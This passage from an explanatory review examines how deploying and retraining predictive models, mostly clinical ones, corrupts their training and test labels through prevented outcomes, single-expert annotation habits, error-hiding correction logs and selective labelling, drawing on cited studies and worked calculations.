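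After one retraining at a rate of 5%, AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model whose predictions had no effect. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors left unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The model would flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the published version of the study.

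Prevented deaths may not explain all of this loss. The simulation also changed 1% of correct predictions of survival into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. Average specificity was 0.60 without any interventions and 0.48 with an intervention rate of 5%. Raising the rate to 50% lowered it only to 0.41.

Using a model can also contaminate the data for future models, even if the hospital never retrains the current one. Vaid and colleagues simulated an alert for acute kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the original training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alerts prevented the injury, the data contained 185 fewer deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

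### CHARTwatch: an estimate from a working hospital system

CHARTwatch predicts which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues examined 100 consecutive alerts, using patients' charts and surveys of clinicians, to help decide whether to retrain the model. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely to act.

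The researchers then simulated retraining with a range of intervention rates, of which 10% was closest to what they had observed. They estimated that contamination would lower AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. If a model with an AUC of 0.76 lost 1% at each of five retrainings, it would end at about 0.72.

This estimate is much lower than the roughly 10% that Vaid and colleagues' model lost at its first retraining, even though their intervention rate was only half as high. The two studies used different patients and outcomes, and only Vaid and colleagues are known to have added neglected patients. Both results come from simulated retraining, so neither shows how much accuracy a live system has lost.

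The accuracy of a model in use is also hard to measure, even if nobody has retrained it. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated an unchanged model whose alerts led to effective treatment. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital might therefore retrain or abandon a model that was working.

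One solution is to estimate how many outcomes the alerts prevented and add them to the observed count. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 30 deteriorate, so 30% of the alerts seem right. If the alerts prevented deterioration in another 20, the true figure is 50%. The method corrected the measurements in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate may be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, and researchers can't check this from the data.

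CHARTwatch's figures are just as hard to interpret. *From compute to care* reports that the AUC for intensive-care transfer or death fell from 0.786 in test data to 0.759 in deployment. Prevented outcomes could explain some of this fall, but so could a change in the patients. For predictions covering the next 48 hours, AUC rose from 0.626 to 0.753.

### Which remedies help?

**Finding the wrong labels.** Automatic checks are good at finding wrong labels when the errors are scattered or come from people. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports average AUCs between 0.90 and 0.995 for separating wrong labels from right ones in image collections with such errors. Errors that come from the model are harder to find. Adam and colleagues tested three methods on labels flipped by a model's false positives; none did well, and none beat chance on credit data. In *Data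 Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, the model had learned the systematic errors, which is also a problem for active label correction.

Adam and colleagues got the best results on the intensive-care records by excluding from training every new case that the model had predicted as positive. This doesn't skew the remaining labels, for the reason given in the section on masking. But the model then gets no new examples of patients it predicts to be high-risk, including those it predicts correctly.

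Colacci and colleagues removed only the patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and concluded that this may help. However, removing patients based on their outcome can distort the risk the model learns. Suppose 100 patients have alerts. Thirty deteriorate, treatment saves another ten, and the other 60 would have been fine anyway. Without alerts, 40% would have deteriorated. The risk in the training data is 30% if everyone is kept, but 100% if the 70 who did well are removed. AUC might not reveal the problem, because it measures only how the model ranks patients.

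Vaid and colleagues tried dropping patients whose predictions clinicians had acted on, and also tried adding a feature that recorded whether clinicians had acted. Both helped, but neither fully repaired the model, and models tended to rely too much on the added feature. Ansari and colleagues warn that such a feature can make the model worse, because treatment often goes to sicker patients and the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

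**Changing the training method.** One option gives less weight to new cases that conflict with a set of clean labels. It did second best on the intensive-care records, but when there was no contamination it did worse than ordinary training. A cheaper option, Hausman rescaling, builds the expected errors into the loss:

probability of a positive record = γ + (1 − γ) × true risk

Here γ is again the false positive rate. If γ is 10%, a patient with a true risk of 20% has a 28% chance of a positive label, so training no longer treats every positive label as a sign of high risk. Adam and colleagues recommend this method because it is easy to add, although it helped less on income data. The formula assumes that every healthy patient is equally likely to get a wrong label, but a model's false positives cluster among healthy patients whose data resemble those of ill patients.

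Experts can correct labels afterwards if they can still find out the truth, for example by judging whether a test was necessary. They can't do this when treatment has changed the outcome, and the prediction may already have influenced their opinion. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after the model's prediction, for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting work. Developers could then leave out cases where the prediction seems unreliable.

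## Does the model learn the task or one expert's judgments?

When one expert supplies all the corrections, the model learns only from that person's judgments. Equally qualified experts often correct the same prediction differently, and the effect on the model depends on why they differ.

### Slips, habits and differences of interpretation

A slip is a random mistake, such as a misplaced click, that the same expert would probably not repeat the next day. A habit is a stable tendency, such as always drawing tumours slightly too large. Experts can also differ because the case or the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer.

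Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true value, βⱼ is error caused by the item itself (a blurred image, for example), ρᵢ is the annotator's habit and σᵢⱼₜ is the slip. They also let the true value differ between annotators for tasks with several valid interpretations.

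Suppose a physician places a border 2 mm too high on average, with random errors of about 3 mm either way. Over *n* similar cases, the random errors leave an average error of about 3 ÷ √*n* mm, which is 0.3 mm after 100 cases and 0.03 mm after 10,000, but the 2 mm offset remains. Differences of interpretation don't average out either. The model learns one expert's reading, and a user who prefers another will see errors where the two differ.

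Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of teams that develop medical imaging AI. The interviewees attributed disagreement between doctors partly to where they had trained, and partly to whether they tended to flag anything suspicious or only clear cases. In one pathology project, half the experts had interpreted a question one way and half the other, which made at least half of the data useless.

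Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, compared random and systematic errors. They added errors to the labels on heart ultrasound images, then trained a network to outline three structures. Random errors had little effect. Systematic errors, such as always drawing the structures too small, did more damage, although the network still performed fairly well when they affected up to half of the labels. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, found a similar pattern with brain tumours.

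A single expert's habit can affect every label, leaving no correct ones to offset it. The resulting errors are also hard to repair automatically. Islam and colleagues tried replacing suspect labels with the network's own predictions. When 12.5% of the labels had systematic border errors, this raised the Dice score of the faulty labels from 0.52 to 0.87, but when half of the labels had them, the score reached only 0.54.

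### Testing the model against a second expert

Developers can check whether a model has fitted one expert's judgments by scoring it against the expert who corrected it and then against other experts' labels for the same cases. Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, using 21 brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Two raters, one with four years' experience of the task and the other with ten, had outlined the lesions. The table shows average Dice scores.

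| Source of the training outlines | Scored against rater 1 | Scored against rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.80 | 0.79 |

A developer who had only rater 1's labels would have reported 0.82 and seen no problem. The two raters' outlines had a Dice score of 0.73 with each other, so each network agreed with the other rater about as well as its own rater did. Training on both raters' labels removed most of the gap.

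The networks also showed the raters' habits more consistently than the raters did. Rater 1 marked less lesion tissue than rater 2 on 15 of the 21 scans, but the network trained on rater 1 marked less than the other network on 20. Averaging would produce this pattern, since training removes some of the slips that had hidden the habit. Doctors use total lesion volume to judge how severe the disease is, so the choice of rater would have affected nearly every patient's result.

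A similar gap appeared when an experienced radiologist outlined bleeding on 28 CT scans both by hand and by correcting a program's proposals. Networks trained on each set of outlines scored 0.86 and 0.87 against outlines made the same way, but 0.79 and 0.80 against the other kind. A model trained on corrections may therefore learn the effects of the correction tool as well as the expert's habits.

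A test set labelled by the same expert can't show whether the model has learned the task or that expert's judgments, because its labels reflect the same habits. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment that put the same errors into the training and validation labels. The models seemed to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. They studied three language datasets for which crowd workers had written the questions. On one dataset, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points when the test questions came from writers the model had not trained on. To check whether those questions were simply harder, the researchers moved a few of a new writer's questions into the training set. On two of the three datasets, accuracy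 on that writer's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the writer's style had been lowering it. The effect may be smaller for label corrections, because they show less of a person's style than whole sentences do.

A gap can also arise because the second expert was less careful. Comparing several experts helps rule this out. Finding no gap proves little if the experts trained together and share a habit.

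A model's predictions sometimes match an expert consensus better than they match the labels of the annotator it learned from. In *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*, researchers trained a model to find multiple sclerosis lesions using one annotator's labels. Its median F1 score was 0.615 against that annotator and 0.667 against an expert consensus. This may be because the consensus removed some of the annotator's occasional mistakes, which the model had not learned.

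### Eleven consultants and eleven classifiers

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using two drug doses and four measurements such as heart rate. They then ran the classifiers on 2,600 records from an outside dataset. Half were from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half were from the last hour before a patient died.

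They measured agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between pairs of classifiers, measured by κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A patient's rating therefore depended heavily on which consultant had labelled the training data.

Two of the consultants show how personal habits carried over:

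| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's own ratings of C | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Classifier's ratings of C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Consultant's own ratings of E | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Classifier's ratings of E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Agreement between these two classifiers was only κ = 0.27. Both were among the best at reproducing their own consultant's ratings, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the difference.

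Some of the disagreement had causes other than the consultants. A classifier trained on only sixty records may behave erratically with new patients. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for whole groups, was 0.383 on the original records and 0.236 on the outside ones. Some of the disagreement was also about where to draw the lines between letters. In a second test, the researchers averaged predictions over five hours and counted less extreme averages as predictions of death or discharge. Group agreement rose from 0.267 in the first test to 0.579 for patients who died, and from 0.174 to 0.294 for patients who went home or to another ward.

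The researchers also tried to build one better model from all the ratings. They counted an A as a prediction of discharge within the hour and an E as a prediction of death, although the consultants had been rating severity, not predicting either. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 out of 1. One trained on the majority vote of only the most "learnable" consultants, whose classifiers best reproduced their ratings, scored 0.438.

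Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking learnability before taking a vote. This removes consultants who apply their rules inconsistently, but it can keep those who always apply a wrong rule, because their judgments are very learnable. In three versions of the outside test, the correlation between learnability and accuracy was 0.51, 0.64 and −0.51, so in the third version the more learnable consultants tended to produce less accurate classifiers.

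### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote works well when most experts are usually right and their mistakes are independent. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share because they all learned the same wrong rule.

Suppose a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina shows a small red dot. Two specialists take it for a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and grade the disease as mild. A third sees a haemorrhage and grades the disease as moderate. When the three look again together, the first two notice the dot's irregular edge and agree that it is a haemorrhage. A model trained on the original majority vote would have learned from the wrong grade.

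Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, found that confusion between these two signs often caused graders to disagree. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed those they had graded differently until they all agreed, a process called adjudication. Measured against the adjudicated grades, each specialist alone caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and they identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

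Adjudication also revealed that the specialists were using different rules. Some had been counting fatty deposits as a sign of swelling at up to twice the distance from the centre of the retina that the protocol allowed. A vote would have given each photograph a label without revealing this difference.

The choice of reference standard also changed what the researchers could learn about their model. Higher-resolution images seemed to improve the detection of mild or worse disease only slightly when measured against majority votes, but AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades. Adjudication is expensive, but Krause and colleagues needed it for only a small part of their data. They trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose its settings.

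Adjudication assumes that a right answer exists, that discussion will find it, and that nobody defers to a colleague just because that colleague is senior or confident. The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so any mistakes they all made remained.

Many developers use less thorough methods. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test AI devices for eye images. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The studies didn't report the number for the rest. Some studies with a single grader adjudicated only the cases where the grader and the device disagreed. This favours the device, because adjudication can find that the device was right in some of those cases, but nobody checks for cases where the device and the grader made the same error.

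### Estimating each expert's error rates

A vote counts every expert equally. Chew and colleagues cite a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. In a simple version, the program:

1. takes the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels;
2. estimates how often each expert gives each label when the guessed truth is "ill" and when it is "healthy";
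3. uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each true label;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(ill | all labels) ∝ P(ill) × Πᵢ P(expert *i*'s label | ill)

Suppose half of all patients are ill, two experts are each right 60% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The first two call a patient healthy and the third says ill. The score for "ill" is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076, and the score for "healthy" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009. The probability of illness is 0.076 ÷ 0.085, or 89%, so the third expert's judgment outweighs the other two.

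The calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent and that each expert's error rates are the same for easy and hard cases. Later versions add a difficulty for each case. Shared habits are a more serious problem, because the calculation starts from the majority vote. It may therefore treat a habit that most of the experts share as correct and rate the one who lacks it as unreliable. The method also needs several people to label the same cases, so it doesn't work on a log of one expert's corrections.

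*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to outlines. Its model makes a shared reference prediction and gives each annotator a separate bias and variance, which roughly correspond to habits and slips, respectively. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than those of an existing method for several annotators, and its accuracy was similar.

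### Keeping the range of opinions

The methods above try to recover one right answer. When several answers are reasonable, developers can train the model to predict how opinions divide. If three of five experts call a mole malignant, the loss for that mole is

loss = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the model's probability of "malignant". The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. This figure means that about 60% of such experts would call the mole malignant, which is different from a 60% chance of cancer.

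This approach assumes that the experts' disagreement is legitimate and that the panel represents the people whose opinions matter. In the pathology project with the misread question, the model would have learned a 50% split caused only by bad wording.

In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) preserved disagreement by training separate models for each expert. Two experts corrected the same detector's predictions of healthy organoids in 80 images. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. The researchers then combined ten models per expert, using a confidence of zero for any model that missed an organoid. If all ten of one expert's models detect an object with a confidence of 0.9 and none of the other's detect it, the combined confidence is 0.45.

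The average gap between confidence and the share of detections that were right was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for 20 models that had each trained on a mixture of both experts' labels. Accuracy was about the same. On 20 images that the two experts had labelled together, models trained on one expert's labels scored 0.44 and 0.45, and models trained on both experts' labels scored 0.46. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy even if they were taught to count very different things. The test was small, and because the same two experts supplied its labels, it couldn't reveal habits they shared.

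### Experts whose criteria change

An expert's standards can also change during the work, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls "criteria drift". In its study, nine software practitioners graded a language model's outputs so that a program could choose automatic graders that matched their judgments. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns.

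One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent labels can therefore misrepresent what an expert now thinks. According to the paper, criteria probably would not settle with more time, because they depend on the outputs people see, and each new model produces different outputs.

A change in experts' criteria can be an improvement. The retina specialists resolved many disagreements by refining their definitions as they talked. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts compared a chatbot's answers with the scores from an automated judge, and their criteria became more descriptive as they found scores they disagreed with. However, seeing the scores may also have anchored their judgment.

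A real change in an expert's standards is hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, which the researchers were not warned about. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied much more, with a correlation of 0.59 between rounds. A person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded ordinary inconsistency. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Despite the paper's title, these results are stronger evidence of inconsistency than of a general drift in standards.

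Zhang and colleagues also adjusted a language-model evaluator to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The chosen ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for an idea repeated in both rounds. Because this correction relies on a single idea, it could have hidden a small real improvement. Without it, though, the researchers might have credited the evaluator with a gain that came from raters becoming more generous.

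A team that corrects a model for months could use the same technique by occasionally mixing old cases into the expert's work without showing the earlier labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones in both directions, the expert is making slips. If they all differ in the same direction, the expert's standard has probably changed, and the older training labels need rechecking.

### When fitting one person is the aim

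A tool that serves one practitioner may be more useful if it works the way they do. Suppose a biologist always counts 10% too many cells. If a model overcounts by the same percentage in both treated and untreated samples, the ratio between them is still correct. A model that switched to another standard halfway through the experiment would do more harm. The Cellpose 2.0 annotator's consistent style was useful for the same reason.

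Telling a model whose judgment to imitate may not be enough to make it do so. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares a shared language model that receives each annotator's ID with separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for each person. The adapters better preserved people's preferred labels and styles of explanation. The paper suggests that the shared model learned an average of everyone's behaviour and made little use of the ID. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) aims to represent both individual styles and the full range of opinions by modelling experts, images and annotations together.

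There is less evidence that personalisation helps people at work. Sporring describes SPA, a program that learns a user's preferences from their choices among several possible outlines and applies them to new images. In a study with five participants, SPA needed less interaction time than MedSAM, a general medical segmentation tool. Another system, HiTTA, has been tested only on simulated preferences, and its evaluation counted the better of two outputs, which a real user would first have to identify.

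Fitting a model to one expert's judgments is harder to justify when other people depend on the results. A patient whose scans are read by two radiologists needs comparable measurements, and students in different classes need comparable marks. A doctor who habitually misses one kind of tumour would not want the model to miss it too. Even a personal tool needs testing on labels that its user made without seeing the model's predictions, with some cases labelled twice to measure the user's consistency. Keeping personal adjustments separate from a shared model, as adapters do, lets a successor remove them when the practitioner leaves.

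## Can correction hide a model's systematic errors?

A correction log records only the errors that somebody marked. If experts mark only real errors, Sporring points out, then

correction rate = error rate × detection rate

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors, the correction rate is 9%. Suppose the rate later falls to 4.5%. The model may have improved, or the reviewer may be catching less:

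| | Error rate | Detection rate | Correction rate | Errors left in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 90% | 9% | 100 |
| The model improves | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 50 |
| The reviewer catches less | 10% | 45% | 4.5% | 550 |

The log shows the same 4.5% in the last two rows, although one leaves 11 times as many errors as the other.

Experts also change some correct answers, which makes the correction rate even harder to interpret. At the rates in the EduPanel experiment, halving a model's error rate from 10% to 5% would lower the share of outputs experts flag from 13.4% to only 11.7%, because most flags are false alarms.

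Retraining can lower the detection rate even if the reviewer never changes. Suppose a model makes visible errors on 8% of cases and errors that the reviewer never notices on another 2%. The reviewer catches 95% of the visible errors. Training on the corrections reduces the visible errors to 1% of cases but doesn't affect the others. The correction rate falls eightfold, from 7.6% to 0.95%, but the error rate falls only from 10% to 3%. The detection rate drops from 76% to 32% because most of the remaining errors are ones the reviewer can't see.

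Higher overall accuracy doesn't prove that reviewers are still catching the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

### Errors that the model and the expert share

Experts are unlikely to correct an error that they would have made themselves. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a way for hospitals to measure how often this happens. Clinicians record their diagnosis before they see the model's, and the model receives the same information. Evaluators then score both against a reference standard. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the results are:

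| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The actual figure is about twice that, so the clinicians would catch fewer of the model's errors than their overall accuracy suggests. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of this kind for a hospital's own clinicians and cases.

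Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed. Amoei and colleagues report that lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, the AI and the radiologists agreed on the stage of 35 of 46 tumours. Two of those shared answers were wrong, and rechecking only the disagreements would have missed both.

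Two other studies found little overlap between AI and human errors, but both had too few errors to show much. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used 30 cases. The AI did poorly on seven and most of the human readers were wrong on six, with one case in common. If the errors were unrelated, an average of 1.4 cases would overlap. In *Development and external validation of a transfer learning-based system*, pathologists missed 25 of 1,418 slides and the AI missed one, so at most one slide could have been missed by both, and none was.

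### Confident errors that nobody reviews

Many systems ask people to check only the predictions that the model is unsure about, as the camera-trap program did, so nobody checks the model's confident errors. Google Research calls these errors "unknown unknowns" in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict whether students will succeed in online courses, where a confident error could lead a teacher not to help a student who needs it.

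In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to look for such errors in two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers searched the web for pages that a classifier would get wrong and earned up to 50 cents for each one, with the highest payments for errors the classifier made with the most confidence. Other people then checked the pages. For comparison, reviewers examined random samples drawn equally from every level of the classifier's confidence.

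| Classifier | Errors among pages that workers submitted | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |

In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had labelled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the random samples were borderline cases. The errors the workers found were also systematic. A new model trained on some of them classified the others well but did badly on the errors from the random samples. The workers had found whole areas where the classifiers failed, which ordinary sampling had mostly missed.

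These percentages aren't estimates of how often the classifiers were wrong, because the workers chose which pages to submit. The payments also affected what the workers found. In an early version, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers had to split the two kinds of error into separate tasks.

Checking only low-confidence outputs can work especially badly for groups that the model handles poorly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that for some such groups, a model can be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Reviewers who see only the low-confidence outputs would then check many correct predictions for the group and miss many of the errors.

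### Errors in rare groups

A high error rate in a small group hardly changes the overall error rate. Suppose a skin-diagnosis model is wrong on 30% of cases from a group that makes up 2% of patients, and on 4% of all other cases. Its overall error rate is about 4.5%. In 1,000 cases, a dermatologist would see about 20 patients from the group. The model would be wrong on about six of them, and those errors would be scattered among about 39 others. Even a dermatologist who corrected all six might not notice what they had in common.

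Models can make more errors in some groups than in others. Daneshjou and colleagues, cited in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), found that dermatology models did noticeably worse on darker skin, which was under-represented in the training data. No study seems to have measured whether experts also miss a larger share of the errors in such groups. Sending uncertain cases to people could even give rare groups more human attention, since *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups.

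Some programs search for failing groups automatically. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition of an error slice, which is a group where

average error in the group − average error overall > τ

with τ a threshold that the developer chooses. Many earlier programs group errors using a model's internal description of each image, then ask a separate language model what the images have in common. That description may be wrong, because the language model knows nothing about how the first model reached its answers.

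CB-SLICE avoids this by working with models that first predict simple concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use them to predict the diagnosis. It has three steps:

1. Change each predicted concept and measure how much the diagnosis changes. Keep the concepts that matter most among the model's errors.
2. Group the errors that have similar patterns of predicted concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

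Konforti and colleagues report that their method recovered known biases better than earlier methods, but it needs cases with known errors and correct concept labels. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the labelling by asking a person to confirm whether selected errors belong to a group, but it also starts from known errors. A developer who ran either method on a correction log would find groups only among the errors that experts had marked.

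### When repair or trust delays the alarm

If experts reliably correct an error, users never see it, and the developer may feel little pressure to fix its cause. Users would then see the error only when the experts left or a hospital ran the model without expert review. This is plausible, but no study appears to have tested it directly.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation of model retraining in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022). A program watched a clinical risk model for decline by adding up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes, and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. When the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes changed a lot, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. When it changed less, retraining prevented the alarm in more than half of the runs.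 Retraining had often restored the model's calibration before the program could detect a problem, so a late or missing alarm didn't necessarily mean that errors were hidden.

Clinicians' trust in the model can also delay an alarm. Treatment changes a patient's outcome, so the program monitored only patients who received standard care without extra treatment. Feng and colleagues compared three levels of trust:

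- **No trust.** Treatment is unrelated to the model's prediction.
- **Calibrated trust.** The chance of treatment equals the predicted risk.
- **Over-trust.** Clinicians treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

When the change mainly affected the patients at highest risk, more trust delayed the alarm substantially because clinicians were treating the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference and may have led to earlier alarms. A hospital therefore needs to consider where a model is likely to fail before it relies on untreated patients' outcomes to detect the failure.

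### Selective labels

Labels are selective when someone's decision determines which cases get labelled. Biopsy results, for example, exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such labels estimates how likely the disease is in patients whom a doctor already suspected of having it, which is not what the model was meant to estimate. The same problem affects testing if a developer measures accuracy only on cases that experts reviewed.

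In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated the effect on testing. They created 10,000 cases and a model that gave each one its true probability, then hid some of the labels in five different ways.

| Cases that keep their labels | Apparent AUROC | Positive predictions that seem right |
|---|---|---|
| All (the true values) | 0.84 | 75% |
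| A random half | 0.84 | 75% |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 63% |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 85% |
| Negatives twice as often as positives | 0.84 | 61% |
| Positives twice as often as negatives | 0.84 | 86% |

In the last two rows, AUROC was unaffected, but the model's perfectly calibrated probabilities looked too high or too low. A system that sends only doubtful outputs for review resembles the row for hard cases, so its model would look worse than it is, and reviewers would still not see its confident errors.

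Corbin and colleagues corrected the estimate by weighting the labelled cases, as in the mole example in the section on masking:

estimated accuracy = Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ ÷ π*ᵢ*) ÷ Σᵢ (1 ÷ π*ᵢ*)

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model is right on case *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and π*ᵢ* is the chance that the case gets a label. Suppose experts check all 100 of a model's doubtful outputs and a random 10% of its 900 confident ones. The model is right on 60 of the 100 and on 81 of the 90. Its unweighted accuracy is 141 ÷ 190, or 74%. Each confident case stands for ten, so the weighted estimate is (60 + 810) ÷ 1,000, or 87%. Weighting recovered the true values in all five of Corbin and colleagues' simulations.

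They also simulated models that advise doctors not to order a blood test when its result is easy to predict. If doctors follow the advice, the remaining results are the hard ones, which made the model's AUROC seem up to 20% lower than it was. They corrected for this by withholding a random share of the alerts so that those tests went ahead. With 5% withheld, for example, each of those results counted 20 times. Withholding fewer alerts saves more tests but makes the estimate less precise.

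Weighting fails if the people who choose the cases use information that the developer doesn't have. Suppose some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and doctors order further tests partly because of symptoms that the model never sees:

| | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |
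| Abnormal ECG | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG means higher risk, although it means lower risk for everyone else. Weighting patients by how often their kind of ECG leads to a test doesn't correct this, because all 170 tested patients with a normal ECG get the same weight, so 47% of them are still ill after weighting.

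*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes this reversal and reports signs of it in hospital records. The study trained three models on patients who had undergone an invasive heart test, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass. AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients but between 0.38 and 0.48 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The comparison isn't exact, because untested patients had no such label and the study used serious heart events within 30 days instead. But on those same untested patients, AUROC varied widely with the type of disease in the training labels. A model trained to recognise blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, scored 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which may not show, scored 0.31.

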